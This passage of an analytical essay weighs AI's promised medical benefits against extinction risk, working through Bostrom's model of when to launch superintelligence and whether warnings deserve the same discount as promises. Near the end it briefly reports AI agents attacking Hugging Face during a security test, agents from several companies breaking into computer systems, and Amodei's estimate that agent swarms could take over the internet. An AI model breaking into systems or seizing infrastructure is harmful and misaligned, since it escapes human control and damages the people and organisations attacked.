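A simplified calculation shows how large the effect is. Suppose that 1% of people die each year, and that people value each future year 1% less than the one before, which is the economist's kind of discounting. A life is then worth

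1 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 50

years at today's value. If AI halves the death rate, the figure rises to 1 / (0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. People should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25%, for that improvement, even if they would risk only 4% to become richer. But if AI reduces the death rate by only a tenth as much, from 1% to 0.95%, the acceptable risk falls to about 2.5%. The economic case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends heavily on the medical promises, and a 90% discount removes most of it.

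### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about AI, now argues that long delays in building superintelligence are usually a mistake for people already alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will eventually die too unless something changes.

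He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching. Most people who want to slow AI intend to launch later, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In his basic model, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

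(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is how fast the risk falls. Waiting beyond that point costs more life through ordinary deaths than it saves through greater safety.

The table applies these formulas to smaller medical benefits than Bostrom's 1,400 years. It assumes that the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value every year. The last row uses the earlier estimate that ending all four of the disease groups from the roadshow video would add about eight years to the average life.

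| What a successful launch brings | Average years left | Highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never | Best time to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An end to ageing | 1,400 | 97% | After 8 months |
| A one-in-ten chance of that, and otherwise nothing | 176 | 77% | After 3 years |
| 20 more years of life | 60 | 33% | After 11 years |
| An end to the four groups of disease | 48 | 17% | After 17 years |

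Discounting the probability of ending ageing by 90% changes Bostrom's answer little, because a tenth of 1,400 years is still a long time. Discounting the date changes it even less. If patients had to wait ten years after the launch for trials to finish, the highest acceptable risk would drop only from 97% to 96%. But someone who expects AI to cure diseases and not end ageing should want to delay the launch by more than a decade. Bostrom's preference for speed therefore depends mainly on the promise that AI will end ageing, which is the most doubtful of the medical promises.

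The averages also leave out people's aversion to risk. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. When he allows for this in his models, the best delays become somewhat longer. He also says that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they have less time to wait.

His largest assumption is to consider only people who are alive today, leaving future generations for later work. In 2003 he showed that very long delays can be justified if future people count fully and waiting makes extinction less likely. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader complained that such an important assumption belonged up front. Another participant replied that the paper's subtitle mentions existing people, and that voters and governments rarely give much weight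 to people who may live thousands of years from now. That is true of governments, but many parents and grandparents care about what happens after they die.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the whole argument for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, he has more to gain from an early launch than a younger person, but he evidently thinks the risk is much higher than Bostrom does, or gives more weight to other people.

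Bostrom would move quickly until researchers have a finished system, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He thinks they will learn most about safety once they have that system to study. He also says a pause could backfire if work moved to less careful companies or countries, or if computing power built up and made progress explosive when the pause ended. If a pause makes extinction more likely for such reasons, it fails the break-even test however heavily one discounts the cures.

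One of his points supports putting specialised medical AI first. If people became confident that a treatment would cut the rate of ageing by 90% within five years, without superintelligence, then waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now. Medical successes that don't depend on the most powerful AI reduce the number of people who would die while we take time to be careful with that AI.

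### Whether warnings deserve the same discount

Many of the people who promise cures also warn of catastrophe, so it may seem inconsistent to discount only the promises. Discounting both by 90% doesn't change the decision about delay. A 5% chance of extinction becomes 0.5%, and the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05, which is still about a tenth of the risk.

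Discounting the risk along with the benefits makes sense for someone who doubts that AI will become very capable. A system too weak to understand Alzheimer's is probably also too weak to take over the world. But doubts about trials and regulators apply only to the benefits. Clinical trials don't slow down criminals who use AI to break into a hospital's computers, and they didn't slow down the AI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI. Amodei wrote in his September essay that a more capable swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Someone whose 90% discount comes entirely from trials and regulators should not discount the 5% risk, and then a year's delay needs to remove only about a hundredth of that risk to be worthwhile.

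Biological weapons fall somewhere in between. If existing data are too poor to predict what a new drug will do in the body, they may also be too poor to predict what a new virus will do, and an attacker can't easily test it on people. But an attacker could copy a virus already known to be deadly. A drug also has to help most patients and harm very few, whereas a weapon can be unreliable and still kill a great many people.

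Some dangers don't require powerful AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, but argues that companies convinced they are racing to build it will care less about the damage they do. So he can dismiss both the promised cures and the predicted extinction and still favour restraint.

Those who distrust the warnings reply that the warnings have a poor record too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The signatories of the 2023 open letter asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. The companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed. Even Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak for people to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.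 In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) adds that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

This record justifies some discount, especially on warnings that came with a date, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to record a correct warning. Some warnings also look wrong because people acted on them. Before 2000, for example, programmers repaired software that couldn't handle the new date. Warnings about smaller harms provide a fairer test, and some have come true. For years, safety researchers said that AI agents might break into computer systems to pursue a goal, and in 2026 agents from several companies did.

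Warnings can also serve a company's interests, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. That motive is a less convincing explanation when staff ask their own employers to slow down. Fortune reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if the companies followed their advice.
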